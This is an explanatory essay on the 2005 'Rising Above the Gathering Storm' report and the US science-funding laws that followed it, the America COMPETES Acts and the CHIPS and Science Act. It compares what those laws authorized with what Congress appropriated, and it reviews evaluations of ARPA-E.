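# "Rising Above the Gathering Storm" and the America COMPETES Act as a model for AI competitiveness laws

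## The 2005 report: its warning, its recommendations and its critics

*Rising Above the Gathering Storm* is a report on American science and technology that the US National Academies released in October 2005 and published in final form in 2007. The Academies are private societies of scientists, engineers and medical experts. The oldest, the National Academy of Sciences, has had a duty to advise the federal government since Congress chartered it in 1863. A committee led by Norman Augustine, the retired head of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, warned that the United States was losing the scientific lead on which its well-paid jobs depended, and asked for twenty federal actions. Congress adopted many of them in the America COMPETES Act of 2007. Lawmakers have since followed a similar sequence for semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI). In this sequence, referred to below as the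 template, experts warn of national decline, both parties vote for rising research budgets, and yearly spending decisions determine what actually happens.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally acts twice before an agency can spend money on a new program. An authorization law creates the program or sets the most that Congress intends to spend on it, but the money comes from an appropriation, usually a yearly law. Different committees write the two laws. A science committee can promise years of growth at no immediate cost, while the appropriators have to fit one year's spending under a ceiling. The appropriations bill that funds the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of non-medical university research, also funds NASA and the FBI, so the three compete for money.

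Suppose a law authorizes $100 million a year for three years of scholarships for science teachers. The agency can't award a single one yet. If the appropriators then provide $40 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, the program gets $40 million in all, and nobody has broken any law. (A senator who voted for the authorization can still truthfully claim to have voted for $300 million.)

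### What followed Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Many Americans concluded that Soviet science and schools had pulled ahead, and that a rocket able to lift a satellite could also carry a warhead across an ocean. Within a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which offered loans to college students, fellowships to graduate students, and grants to schools for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. NSF's appropriation rose from $52 million in fiscal 1958 to $138 million in fiscal 1959.

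This episode is the basis for the Sputnik comparison, the argument that a rival's advance should prompt a national effort like the one after 1957. The education act's sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama, had wanted federal aid to students before Sputnik, but alarm over the satellite got them the votes. The episode shows how well alarm can build support for a bill that someone has already prepared, which also fairly describes 2005.

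### Ten weeks' work

In May 2005 Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, told a planning meeting at the Academies that he wanted specific steps to keep the country ahead in science. He and Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat from New Mexico, followed up with a letter on May 27. Sherwood Boehlert and Bart Gordon, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent another. The lawmakers asked for the top ten actions, in priority order. The Academies paid for the study themselves.

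The committee had twenty members. Five were current or former heads of large companies (Lockheed Martin, Intel, DuPont, Exxon Mobil and Merck), and five were current or former university presidents. Three members had Nobel Prizes, and one ran Maryland's public schools. Steven Chu later became secretary of energy, and Robert Gates became secretary of defense. Ron Hira, a public policy scholar who had reviewed the draft, later noted in *U.S. Workers in a Global Job Market*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that no one on the committee represented workers. That omission matters because employers and universities gain when scientists are plentiful, while the scientists who have to compete with the newcomers may not.

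The committee was able to finish in ten weeks because it did little new research. It began with thirteen papers that summarized earlier studies, then convened 66 experts in five focus groups and asked each group for three actions. Thirty-seven reviewers read the draft. Physics Today's *‘Gathering Storm’ Report Urges Strong Federal Action* (2005) counted more than a dozen earlier reports with the same basic message. The committee's report differed in having a list specific enough to turn into bills and four legislators who had asked for it. A standing-room crowd attended its release on October 12, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *New Academies Report on Ensuring America’s Economic Future* (2005).

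The report takes its title from Winston Churchill's *The Gathering Storm* (1948), the first volume of his history of the Second World War. The book describes how Britain and its allies watched Germany rearm through the 1930s and failed to act in time. The title suited the committee's warning about a slow, visible danger that was easy to put off dealing with.

### The twenty actions

The legislators had asked for ten actions and got twenty, because the committee thought the pieces depended on one another. (More researchers are of little use without money for their research.) AIP's *Recommendations from New National Academies Report* (2005) lists them under the committee's four headings:

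- "10,000 Teachers, 10 Million Minds" covered schools, in three actions. The government would recruit 10,000 science and mathematics teachers a year with four-year scholarships, in return for five years in public schools. It would retrain 250,000 existing teachers. And it would raise the number of students in advanced science and mathematics courses from 1.2 million to 4.5 million by 2010, partly by paying $100 for each exam passed.
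- "Sowing the Seeds" covered research, in six. Federal spending on long-term basic research would grow by 10% a year for seven years. Each year 200 young researchers would receive grants of $500,000, spread over five years. Laboratories and equipment would get $500 million a year, and agencies would reserve at least 8% of their research budgets for risky projects. The Department of Energy would gain an agency for high-risk energy technology, ARPA-E, modeled on the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. There would also be a presidential innovation award.
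- "Best and Brightest" covered universities and immigration, in seven: 25,000 new undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships a year, a tax credit for employers who pay for continuing education, faster visa processing, an extra year's stay for foreigners with new American doctorates, preference for skilled immigrants, and looser "deemed export" rules, under which a professor may need a license to teach unclassified technology to a foreign student.
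- "Incentives for Innovation" covered business, in four: patent reform, a stronger tax credit for research and development (R&D), tax incentives for innovating in the United States, and broadband for everyone.

Of the report's targets, later laws copied the one for research, which was 10% budget growth a year for seven years. That growth would multiply a budget by 1.1⁷, or about 1.95. An authorization of this kind is a doubling path, meaning a schedule of yearly increases that would double an agency's budget if they continued and Congress fully funded them. Future appropriators decide whether both conditions are met.

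The committee estimated that the whole package would cost about $9 billion to over $20 billion a year, a figure it called "back of the envelope." Physics Today printed a much lower range, from $500 million to a little over $5 billion. The committee's range is the better guide, since Augustine and colleagues later estimated the cost at roughly $19 billion a year once the whole package was running.

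### From laboratories to jobs

The argument that a physics grant in Illinois can protect a job in Ohio starts from economic growth. The National Academies committee wrote that technology had accounted for up to half of US economic growth since 1946 and at least two-thirds of productivity growth. It cited an estimate by Michael Mandel, chief economist of *Business Week*, that without innovation the economy would have grown at about 2.5% a year instead of 3.6%. Over fifty years, that difference would make the economy about 40% smaller ([1.025/1.036]⁵⁰ ≈ 0.59).

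Developing new technology takes researchers, who either are educated in American schools or come from abroad, so the report made recommendations on both teachers and visas. Companies like to put factories near laboratories, and the people who work in both pay taxes. Augustine told the House Science Committee in October 2005 that if good jobs went abroad, Americans would lose their purchasing power and the government would lose the revenue that pays for health care and national security.

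According to the report, other countries could now do all of this too. Multinational companies ran fewer than 50 research centers in China in 1997 and more than 600 by mid-2004. A company could hire about five chemists in China for the cost of one in the United States. Meanwhile, U.S. federal R&D spending had fallen from 1.9% of the economy in 1964 to 0.8%.

The committee didn't give enough support for its claim that Americans would become poorer because others were catching up. The weak step in its argument is the one from American research to American jobs. Mandel's arithmetic shows that economies grow when they use new technology, but not that they have to invent it at home. A drug discovered in Shanghai can treat patients in Cleveland. The committee's own chapter also contained reasons for calm. It cited an estimate that about 225,000 US jobs would move overseas each year, in an economy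 where private employers had created more than 30 million jobs in 2004 and shed about 29 million. It also noted that more corporate research money was entering the country than leaving it. These objections don't make the recommendations bad, since basic research may well be worth doubling whatever China does.

The 2005 warning also had no single event like the launch of Sputnik behind it, and William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, called the problem a "creeping crisis". The committee invoked Sputnik through comparisons instead. Its list of worrying indicators compared physics degrees in 2004 with those in the year before Sputnik, and its chapter on universities placed a box on the National Defense Education Act next to the proposal for graduate fellowships. Anyone with a shortwave radio could confirm the Soviet achievement in 1957, but the 2005 warning rested entirely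 on statistics, and some of the most striking ones were wrong.

### The engineers who weren't there

The report's most quoted figures were its counts of new engineers: 600,000 a year in China, 350,000 in India and 70,000 in the United States. The Chinese number came from *Fortune* magazine, according to the news site Inside Higher Ed. Researchers at Duke University, including Vivek Wadhwa, checked it and found that it included people whose training resembled that of a motor mechanic. In February 2006 the Academies revised the report, which then listed about 350,000 graduates with four-year degrees in engineering, computer science and information technology for China and 140,000 for the United States.

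The corrected figures reduced China's lead from more than 8:1 to 2.5:1. Since China had 4.4 times as many people, the United States was ahead per person by roughly 75% on those figures.

By then President George W. Bush had announced a competitiveness plan in the State of the Union address, and politicians of both parties went on quoting the old numbers. Deborah Stine, the study's director, replied that the figure was one line in more than 500 pages and that changing it left the recommendations intact. She was right about the recommendations, but the change did more to weaken the report's case for urgency, which was what it added to a dozen earlier reports. The scare may even have backfired, since some academics reported that strong engineering students were wondering whether to enter a field that China seemed destined to dominate.

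The physics comparison was also wrong. The original text claimed that American colleges awarded almost twice as many physics degrees in 1956 as in 2004. The National Academies' *July 2008 Revisions* (2008) corrected this to say that physics made up twice as large a *proportion* of all bachelor's degrees in 1956, the year before Sputnik. The total number of bachelor's degrees had more than quadrupled by 2004, so colleges awarded about twice as many physics degrees that year as in 1956, the reverse of the original claim.

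### Was there a shortage?

Several of the most expensive actions would have produced more people with degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The critics had a stronger case than the committee on whether the country lacked such people, which is a separate question from whether China had more of them.

Lowell and Salzman (2007) wrote *Into the Eye of the Storm* for the Urban Institute, a Washington research group. They compared graduation figures with hiring and found that colleges turned out far more scientists and engineers each year than employers hired. They also found that American students ranked about level with those of other leading countries, and that the main problem was among the lowest performers. If that's right, paying teenagers to pass advanced exams aims at the wrong students. Comparing graduates with hires is a flawed measure because it counts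 a physicist who leaves for Wall Street as surplus even if laboratories would have liked to keep her, although an employer who badly wants a physicist can offer more money.

The under secretary of defense for personnel asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to review the evidence. In *U.S. Competitiveness in Science and Technology*, Galama and Hosek (2008) compared the claims of decline with data on research spending, schooling and the science workforce. They argued that the country remained the global leader in innovation, and titled their newspaper summary *U.S. Science is Holding its Own*. The committee had also called the United States "still the undisputed leader" in research, and credited it with 40% of the world's R&D spending and 35% of its scientific articles. The two sides mostly agreed about the country's position in 2005 but disagreed about how it would change, and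 a good current position is weak evidence about that.

Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer at the Sloan Foundation, made the most useful criticism, because it includes a mechanism. He was one of the report's 37 reviewers, whom the Academies don't ask to endorse the conclusions. In testimony to Congress in 2007 and in the book *Falling Behind?* (2014), he argued that there was no general shortage of scientists and engineers. Particular fields sometimes run short, but a general shortage would lead to fast-rising pay and easy careers, and many young scientists had neither.

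Teitelbaum also counted five rounds since the Second World War of what the book calls alarm, boom and bust. Someone warns that the country is falling behind. Congress raises research budgets, and universities admit more doctoral students to do the work. By the time those students graduate, most of a decade later, attention has shifted and budgets have flattened. They struggle to find jobs, which discourages younger students from entering the field and helps bring on the next warning. The boom after Sputnik ended around 1970 with physicists and engineers out of work. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate, which left a large cohort of young biologists competing for grants. If Teitelbaum is right, a plan to double research budgets can do harm if it stops halfway, because the students have already enrolled.

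### "Rapidly Approaching Category 5"

In 2010 the Academies' presidents asked the committee to revisit its report. Seventeen of the original twenty members took part; Chu and Gates were in the cabinet, and the biologist Joshua Lederberg had died. They concluded unanimously, in the National Academies' *Rising Above the Gathering Storm, Revisited* (2010), that the outlook had worsened. The federal debt had grown from $8 trillion to $13 trillion, schools had barely improved, and other countries had moved quickly. The subtitle, "Rapidly Approaching Category 5", refers to the strongest class of hurricane.

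The members conceded that the United States could no longer match China and India in numbers of engineers, but wrote that it did not need to. It needed enough people able to do original work. They also described a "paradox" about shortages. Most business leaders reported too few scientists and engineers, yet a domestic shortage might no longer be possible for routine work, since a company that can't find people at home moves the job abroad. The members were also relaxed about scientists who leave for law or business.

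They conceded that the call for more researchers assumed Congress would double federal research spending, which would create the demand for them. This is a reasonable answer to Lowell and Salzman, but it is open to Teitelbaum's objection because it makes the case for training more scientists depend on appropriations that Congress had not yet made. They noted in the same document that the health research budget had eroded soon after Congress doubled it.

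The evidence was as uneven as before. The committee listed several pages of "factoids", including that Americans spent more on potato chips than their government spent on energy research. Another ranked the United States 48th in the world for mathematics and science education, but that ranking came from a World Economic Forum survey of business executives' opinions, not from a test of students.

The committee was right about China's rise as a scientific power, and if anything too cautious. The 2005 report cited a Goldman Sachs projection that China's economy could become the world's second largest by 2016; it passed Japan's to do so in 2010. The follow-up reported that China's output of research articles had quadrupled between 1998 and 2006. By 2016 Chinese authors were publishing more science and engineering papers than Americans, according to the US National Science Board. In 2022 Japan's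 science policy institute found that China was also ahead in the most-cited 1% of papers, a measure that is hard to inflate just by publishing more. Chinese universities have awarded more STEM doctorates than American ones since about 2007.

The predictions about American workers were much less accurate. The follow-up warned that the country's ability to provide rewarding jobs would decline faster and faster unless policy changed, but unemployment fell from nearly 10% in 2010 to 3.5% in late 2019. The members also doubted that unskilled wages in China would rise much in the foreseeable future, but the average pay of Chinese migrant workers more than doubled over the next decade. Many Americans did lose their jobs because of competition from China, but the losses were worst in towns that made things like furniture and clothing, where training more physics graduates would have done little to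 help.

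## The America COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010: what was promised and what was paid for

In the State of the Union address on January 31, 2006, within four months of the report's release, President Bush announced the American Competitiveness Initiative, a plan to double the combined budgets of three research agencies over ten years. The agencies were NSF, the laboratories of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains federal measurement standards, and the Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Science, which funds physical science and the national laboratories. The plan implied growth of about 7% a year, while the committee had asked for 10%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *America COMPETES Act*, a 2009 briefing for lawmakers, the administration never explained the lower figure, but it did point out that money was limited and that the committee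 had wanted the increases to come "ideally through reallocation of existing funds."

In 2007 the House passed five separate science bills, two of them named after headings in "Rising Above the Gathering Storm", and then combined them into one. The Senate substituted its own text in July, and negotiators merged the two versions in under two weeks. The resulting America COMPETES Act (short for "Creating Opportunities to Meaningfully Promote Excellence in Technology, Education, and Science") passed the House by 367 to 57 and the Senate without objection, and Bush signed it on August 9, 2007. But Bush, whose administration would write the next budget request, also complained that the act created more than thirty new programs, most of them duplicative or counterproductive, and said that the work of one of them, the energy agency ARPA-E, was better left to private companies.

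### What Congress took from the report

Most of the recommendations on research and schools made it into the act in some form. Congress authorized rising budgets for the three agencies, grants for young researchers, ARPA-E, training for science teachers, and support for advanced high school courses. Congress weakened some of the recommendations. For example, the committee had wanted agencies to reserve at least 8% of their research budgets for risky projects, but Congress only expressed the opinion that each agency should set aside an "appropriate" percentage.

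Congress largely left taxes, visas and patents out of the act. The act set up two committees to study such indirect measures, according to the Congressional Research Service, and otherwise relied on direct spending. One likely reason is that the science committees could not write tax law, which belongs to the House Ways and Means and Senate Finance committees, or immigration and patent law, which belong to the Judiciary committees. Changes in these areas also face organized opposition, while few people lobby against funding for physics. Congress overhauled patent law in 2011 and made the research tax credit permanent in 2015, through separate laws.

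The drawback of this selection was that nearly everything Congress kept from the report needed new money every year, whereas a new visa rule or tax credit takes effect once it is law.

The act authorized $32.7 billion for fiscal years 2008 to 2010, and its successor authorized $45.5 billion for 2011 to 2013. *The America COMPETES Acts* (Gonzalez 2015), another Congressional Research Service briefing, explains that the first figure leaves out the Office of Science in 2008 and 2009. A 2005 energy law had already authorized $4.6 billion and $5.2 billion for the office in those years. Adding these amounts brings the first total to $42.5 billion, so the second was only about 7% larger.

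### The doubling path in numbers

A budget that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 10.4%, the rate in the 2007 act, that takes seven years (1.104⁷ ≈ 2.00). Gonzalez compared the authorized and actual growth of the three agencies' combined research accounts:

| Combined research accounts | Average yearly growth from 2006 | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized by the 2007 act, through 2010 | 10.4% | 7.0 |
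| Appropriated through 2010 | 6.3% | 11.3 |
| Authorized by the 2010 act, through 2013 | 6.4% | 11.2 |
| Appropriated through 2013 | 3.1% | 22.7 |

(Gonzalez rounds the last figure to about 22 years.)

The 3.1% appears to be the average annual growth rate over all seven years since 2006, which makes the second period look better than it was. The accounts had grown to about 1.28 times their 2006 level by 2010 (1.063⁴), but were at about 1.24 times that level by 2013 (1.031⁷). They therefore shrank by about 3% over three years in which the 2010 act had authorized growth of about 21%. Consumer prices rose by about 16% between 2006 and 2013, so inflation accounted for most of the remaining gain.

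### Why the money fell short

The first shortfall was partly due to timing. Bush signed the act less than eight weeks before fiscal 2008 began, when appropriators had already done much of their work. NSF received about $6.1 billion that year, while the act had authorized $6.6 billion.

In February 2009, during the recession, Congress passed a stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which gave NSF about $3 billion on top of its regular $6.5 billion. The total was well above NSF's authorization of $7.3 billion, and this was the only time in these years that the agency's funding exceeded its authorization. But the stimulus was a one-time supplement, and in 2010 NSF received $6.9 billion, with an authorization of $8.1 billion. A university that used the extra money to take on doctoral students in 2009 had to find other support for them by about 2012, a small version of the boom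 and bust that Teitelbaum had warned about.

Congress renewed the act in December 2010, but with a slower schedule for doubling research funding and less money for schools. The Senate again raised no objection. The House vote was 228 to 130, with opponents arguing against new spending while the deficit was so large. President Obama signed the renewal on January 4, 2011, three months into the first fiscal year it covered. In April, after a budget deal with the new Republican majority in the House, Obama's communications director wrote that "we will no longer double the funding of key research and development agencies." The administration still asked Congress for large increases in 2012, but *America Competes 2010* (Gonzalez, 2011) found that the administration's own longer-term projections implied a doubling period of nearly 20 years.

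That August, Congress and Obama ended a standoff over the federal debt with the Budget Control Act, which capped annual appropriations for a decade. The law also required automatic cuts, known as sequestration, if Congress failed to agree on further savings. Congress did not agree, and in March 2013 the cuts took about 5% from most domestic programs. NSF's final budget that year was about $6.9 billion, the same as in 2010, although Congress had authorized $8.3 billion.

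### The 2013 audit

The 2010 act required a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *America Competes Acts* (2013) found that Congress had appropriated $52.4 billion of the $62.2 billion authorized for 2008 to 2012, or 84%.

That sounds like a promise mostly kept, but it's the wrong number to judge the acts by. More than 99% of the money went to the entire budgets of NSF, NIST and the Office of Science, which all existed before 2007 and would have received billions of dollars anyway. What the acts promised was growth. If NSF's budget had stayed at its 2007 level of $5.9 billion, the agency would have received $29.5 billion over the five years. The acts authorized about $37.2 billion, and regular appropriations came to $33.2 billion. So NSF got $3.7 billion of a promised $7.7 billion increase, a little under half. (The stimulus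 would raise that to almost seven-eighths.)

The acts also set funding levels for 40 individual programs. All 12 that existed before 2007 received money, but only six of the 28 new ones did. By 2013, ARPA-E was the only one of those six still operating in full. Three had lost their funding by 2012, and the Commerce Department was still setting up the other two, both loan guarantee programs.

Appropriators turned down agency requests for only four of the 22 new programs that got no money. Agencies never requested money for the other 18, and officials most often told GAO that they already ran something similar or could do the work within an existing program. The Office of Science, for instance, didn't request money for "Discovery Science and Engineering Innovation Institutes" because they would have duplicated its other work. Some officials thought a program didn't fit their agency's mission,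 or had higher priorities. These decisions were often reasonable. Congress had created programs that the agencies did not want to run, and in 2010 it repealed nine.

School programs fell furthest short of their promised funding. Congress never funded Math Now, a program for elementary and middle schools, or the new program for advanced high school courses, even though the Department of Education requested money for both. The department's only new program to receive money, Teachers for a Competitive Tomorrow, got about $2.2 million a year for three years. That is about $220 for each of the 10,000 teachers the 2005 committee had wanted to recruit every year.

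### Did the acts raise budgets?

The acts could be said to have succeeded if budgets rose more than they would have otherwise, if the programs worked, or if the country became more competitive. Success in one sense doesn't imply success in the others. A research agency could get twice the money and spend it badly, or spend it well without any visible effect on the national economy.

The acts probably had a modest effect on budgets for a few years. NSF's regular budget grew by about 5% a year between 2007 and 2010, compared with 2% to 3% in the four years before, but did not increase after 2010. Bush had asked for faster growth in early 2006, a year and a half before the first act, so some of the 2007 to 2010 increase would likely have come without it.

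The best argument for the 2007 act is that it helped Congress direct stimulus money in early 2009. Congress wanted to spend a great deal quickly, and the act supplied a list of agencies that both parties had already agreed to expand. ARPA-E is the clearest example. It had existed only on paper for more than a year when it received $15 million in a regular appropriation and then $400 million from the stimulus, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026). Without the recession, it might well have joined the 22 other new programs that received no money. The education act of 1958 was also ready when Sputnik launched, though the 2009 emergency had nothing to do with foreign competition.

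### How well ARPA-E works

ARPA-E's program directors, who serve for a few years, choose a technical problem, invite proposals, and pick winners using their own judgment as well as reviewers' comments. They then set milestones and can stop a project that keeps missing them. Awards typically last about three years.

Critics in Congress suspected that the agency was paying for work that companies would have funded anyway. A 2012 GAO review that Gonzalez summarized mostly supported the agency. Of 121 winning projects, 91 were based on concepts that nobody had proven in a laboratory, and 18 of the winners had previously received private investment.

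The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) drew on agency data, case studies and interviews covering ARPA-E's first six years. About half of the projects had published results in peer-reviewed journals, 13% had obtained patents, and a quarter had attracted further funding. The assessment concluded that the agency was not failing and did not need reform. It did not compare costs with benefits, because the data did not exist and energy technologies usually take decades to reach the market. Its conclusion therefore means only that nothing had visibly gone wrong, and the percentages mean little without a comparison to similar projects that the agency did not fund.

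Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues made such a comparison in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (2020). They studied 1,287 American clean-technology firms founded between 2005 and 2010, including the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The others included applicants that ARPA-E had rejected but encouraged, firms funded by a more traditional DOE office, and firms with neither connection. The researchers adjusted for each firm's age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

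The funded start-ups later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms. In a smaller sample of closely matched companies, the plausible range was 1.5 to 3.2 times. Rejected applicants patented no more than other firms did, which suggests that the difference did not arise only because inventive companies applied. But Goldstein and colleagues could not rule out that the program directors were good at spotting companies that were about to patent a lot. ARPA-E also encourages its awardees to patent, so the higher count may partly reflect more filings for the same inventions.

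The business results were less impressive. Funded start-ups did better than rejected applicants at raising venture capital, surviving, and being bought or listed on the stock market. They showed no statistically significant advantage over other clean-technology firms, but with only 25 companies, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a commercial benefit from ARPA-E's money. For venture capital, the estimates were compatible with anything from a 30% disadvantage to a fivefold advantage.

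The same data give a reason to distrust comparisons with rejected applicants, which can make ARPA-E's winners look more successful than they were. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had already raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the applicants that ARPA-E turned down. After 2010, the rejected firms raised significantly less than ordinary clean-technology firms, even after the adjustments.

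The National Academies' second assessment of ARPA-E, released in August 2026, found that companies with awards gained more patents and follow-on funding than companies that applied without success, according to the Academies' news release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reported that ARPA-E had by then given $4.2 billion to more than 1,700 projects, which had produced at least 173 companies, and that those companies had raised $15.2 billion from private investors. That investment shows confidence in the companies but doesn't show that they were profitable, and some of them would have attracted investors without ARPA-E.

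Individual cases are mixed. Grist described Fervo, a geothermal company that received ARPA-E support as early as 2019 and went public in 2026. It also described Natron, a battery company that shut down in 2025 after it could not find investors for a planned $1.4 billion factory. An agency that takes risks should have some failures like Natron, and a few very large successes could pay for the rest.

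The reviewers were not fully independent either. The Academies had recommended creating ARPA-E, DOE paid for the 2026 study, and the Academies, to their credit, disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised a firm that invests in energy start-ups, including some with ARPA-E funding, and the other supervised researchers funded by ARPA-E. The study by Goldstein and colleagues therefore deserves more weight than the 2026 study on whether awards help companies succeed.

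ARPA-E has survived repeated attempts by President Trump to close or shrink it. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) requested $200 million for the agency, down from $460 million in 2025, while still citing the 2007 act as its legal basis. Congress provided $350 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* reported that the administration proposed another cut of $150 million, or 43%, for 2027. The agency is still starting new work. Patel's *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (2026) described a scheme, announced on December 2, intended to speed up funding decisions for exploratory research.

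### Teachers and prizes

NSF's Robert Noyce Teacher Scholarships pay students and professionals in STEM fields to train as schoolteachers, in return for teaching for a set period in schools that struggle to recruit. The program predates the 2007 act, which authorized $345 million for it over three years. A University of Minnesota team using several methods concluded that the program was producing STEM teachers as intended. A separate panel of outside experts reviewed a random sample of awards and noted that about two-thirds of the scholars left their assigned schools once their required service ended. Some moved to other schools, and others quit teaching.

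Those findings, which GAO summarized, don't show what the act achieved. The Minnesota data came from 2003 to 2007, before any of the newly authorized money, and counting the scholars who became teachers doesn't show how many would have taught without a scholarship. The team also found that scholars tended to stay where they had family and friends nearby and a short commute, so it suggested recruiting people who already lived near the schools.

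An evaluation of another NSF program, a traineeship in interdisciplinary research, shows how much a comparison group can matter. Among the program's doctoral graduates, 94% said it had helped them get their current job. But evaluators found no significant difference in finding work between these graduates and those from similar departments who had not taken part.

The 2010 act also let all federal agencies offer prizes for solving technical problems, which only some could do before. Gonzalez reported that agencies had started 68 competitions under this provision by 2014. It was easier to carry out than most of the act's provisions because agencies could pay for prizes from their existing budgets. It is unclear how much the prizes achieved. The number of competitions measures only activity, and a review of federal prizes from 2010 to 2014, including those under older laws, classed only 2%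 as attempts at the most ambitious goals, such as creating a new market.

### Did the country become more competitive?

GAO did not try to answer this, saying that competitiveness has several definitions and is hard to measure under any of them. One common measure is the trade balance in high-technology goods. The United States last ran a surplus in these goods in 2001, and its deficit grew from $55.5 billion in 2008 to about $80 billion in 2013. By that measure, the country became less competitive while the acts were in force. But an iPhone that Apple designs in California and a contractor assembles in China counts as a high-technology import, so the trade balance can worsen while an American company prospers.

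Even a perfect measure would probably not have detected the acts' effects. NSF's $3.7 billion in extra regular funding averaged about $740 million a year, or about 0.005% of a roughly $15 trillion economy. Basic research can repay its cost many times over, but the returns usually take decades and often go partly to other countries. The recession and recovery moved American jobs and wages far more in those years than any grant program could have.

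## The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022: funded factories and underfunded research

The spending targets in the 2010 act ran out in 2013, and NSF had none for the next nine years. Congress set new ones in August 2022 in the CHIPS and Science Act. The law provided money to pay companies to build semiconductor factories, but it only authorized rising budgets for research agencies and left Congress to appropriate the money later.

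### The bills behind the law

The science half of the act began as the Endless Frontier Act, which Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced in May 2020. It would have given NSF a new technology directorate (NSF's word for a main division) with $100 billion over five years, more than twice the whole agency's funding at the time. The chip half began a month later as a bill by Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner. Congress included a version of it in the defense authorization law of January 2021 but provided no money for it.

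The Senate combined the two efforts in the US Innovation and Competition Act, which passed by 68 to 32 in June 2021. The House passed its own bill, the America COMPETES Act of 2022, by 222 to 210 in February 2022, with one Republican in favor. Negotiators could not reconcile the two bills, so in July party leaders cut the package down to chips and research. The Senate passed it by 64 to 33 and the House by 243 to 187, with only 24 House Republicans voting yes. This was a much narrower coalition than in 2007, when 367 House members voted for the first COMPETES Act. President Biden signed the law on August 9, fifteen years to the day after Bush signed the 2007 act.

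The House reused the COMPETES name from the 2007 act for its bill, but the letters now stood for "Creating Opportunities for Manufacturing, Pre-Eminence in Technology, and Economic Strength." Schumer and Young named their bill after *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime research chief, argued for federal support of basic research.

Norman Augustine is another direct link to 2005. In September 2020 he and Neal Lane, a former NSF director, led a report for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences called *The Perils of Complacency*. It followed up on their 2014 report, which recommended that federal spending on basic research grow by at least 4% a year after inflation. The 2020 report came out four months after Schumer and Young introduced their bill, so it may have helped the bill advance but can't have inspired it.

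The other similarities don't show that the 2005 report influenced the 2022 law. At the signing, Biden said that federal R&D spending had fallen from 2% of the economy to less than 1%. The 2005 committee had used nearly the same comparison, but so had many other people. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who ran the chip program, compared it in 2023 to President Kennedy's moon program, a comparison similar to the Sputnik one, and asked colleges to triple their graduates in chip-related fields. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) groups the 2022 law with three earlier ones because they share a concern about American technological leadership. The earliest, from 2002, would have doubled NSF's budget in five years, so this kind of promise is older than "Rising Above the Gathering Storm."

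### Why the chip half came with money

The law provided $52.7 billion for chips over five years, without requiring Congress to approve the money each year. It set aside $39 billion for factories, $11 billion for research and development, and most of the rest for defense. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25% of what they invested in chip plants. The credit had no overall cap, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025.

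About $174 billion of the $280 billion total cited in news reports was for research, space and other programs, and nearly all of that was authorized rather than appropriated. NSF's authorized budget rose from $11.9 billion in 2023 to $18.9 billion in 2027. The law also set rising targets for the DOE Office of Science and NIST. Brookings' *The bold vision of the CHIPS and Science Act* (2023) describes the three agencies' targets as a path to doubling their budgets. The law gave NSF a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) and a list of key technologies to guide its work, including AI, quantum computing and biotechnology.

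The chip bill followed a visible shock, which the 2005 warning lacked. In 2021 a worldwide chip shortage stopped production at car factories and raised car prices. Most of the world's advanced chips also came from Taiwan, which China claims. Chip companies had more leverage than universities because they could credibly threaten to build abroad. In June 2022 Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for its Ohio factory because Congress had not yet passed the subsidies.

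### What the chip money bought

The Commerce Department took more than two years to finalize most of the large awards. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, won $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. The first plant began volume production in late 2024 and has made chips for Apple and Nvidia. Samsung scaled back its plans in Texas, and the department cut the company's award from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion.

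Intel won the largest award. It opened an advanced plant in Arizona in 2025 but delayed the opening of its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. According to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), the company canceled plants in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

Estimates of the jobs created are less certain. Mills (2026), in *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone*, reported that a January 2026 working paper put the total at about 42,000 to 54,000, including indirect jobs. The Commerce Department was projecting more than 115,000 jobs in manufacturing and construction, many of which will end when construction finishes. The program's main purpose was to secure a supply of chips that a war or blockade in Asia could not cut off, so TSMC's output in Arizona is a better measure of its success than any employment figure.

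Critics doubt that the grants caused the investment. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, before Cornyn and Warner had introduced their bill. That project was a single $12 billion plant, and by the time TSMC won its grant in 2024, it was planning three plants for $65 billion. The subsidies probably affected the size of the project more than its location. President Trump, who called the law "a horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025, argued that tariffs would bring factories without grants, and TSMC did pledge another $100 billion that month. It received no new grant, but the tax credit can return a large part of what it spends. Other critics complained that the Biden administration attached too many conditions to the grants, such as requiring companies that sought more than $150 million to provide child care for their workers.

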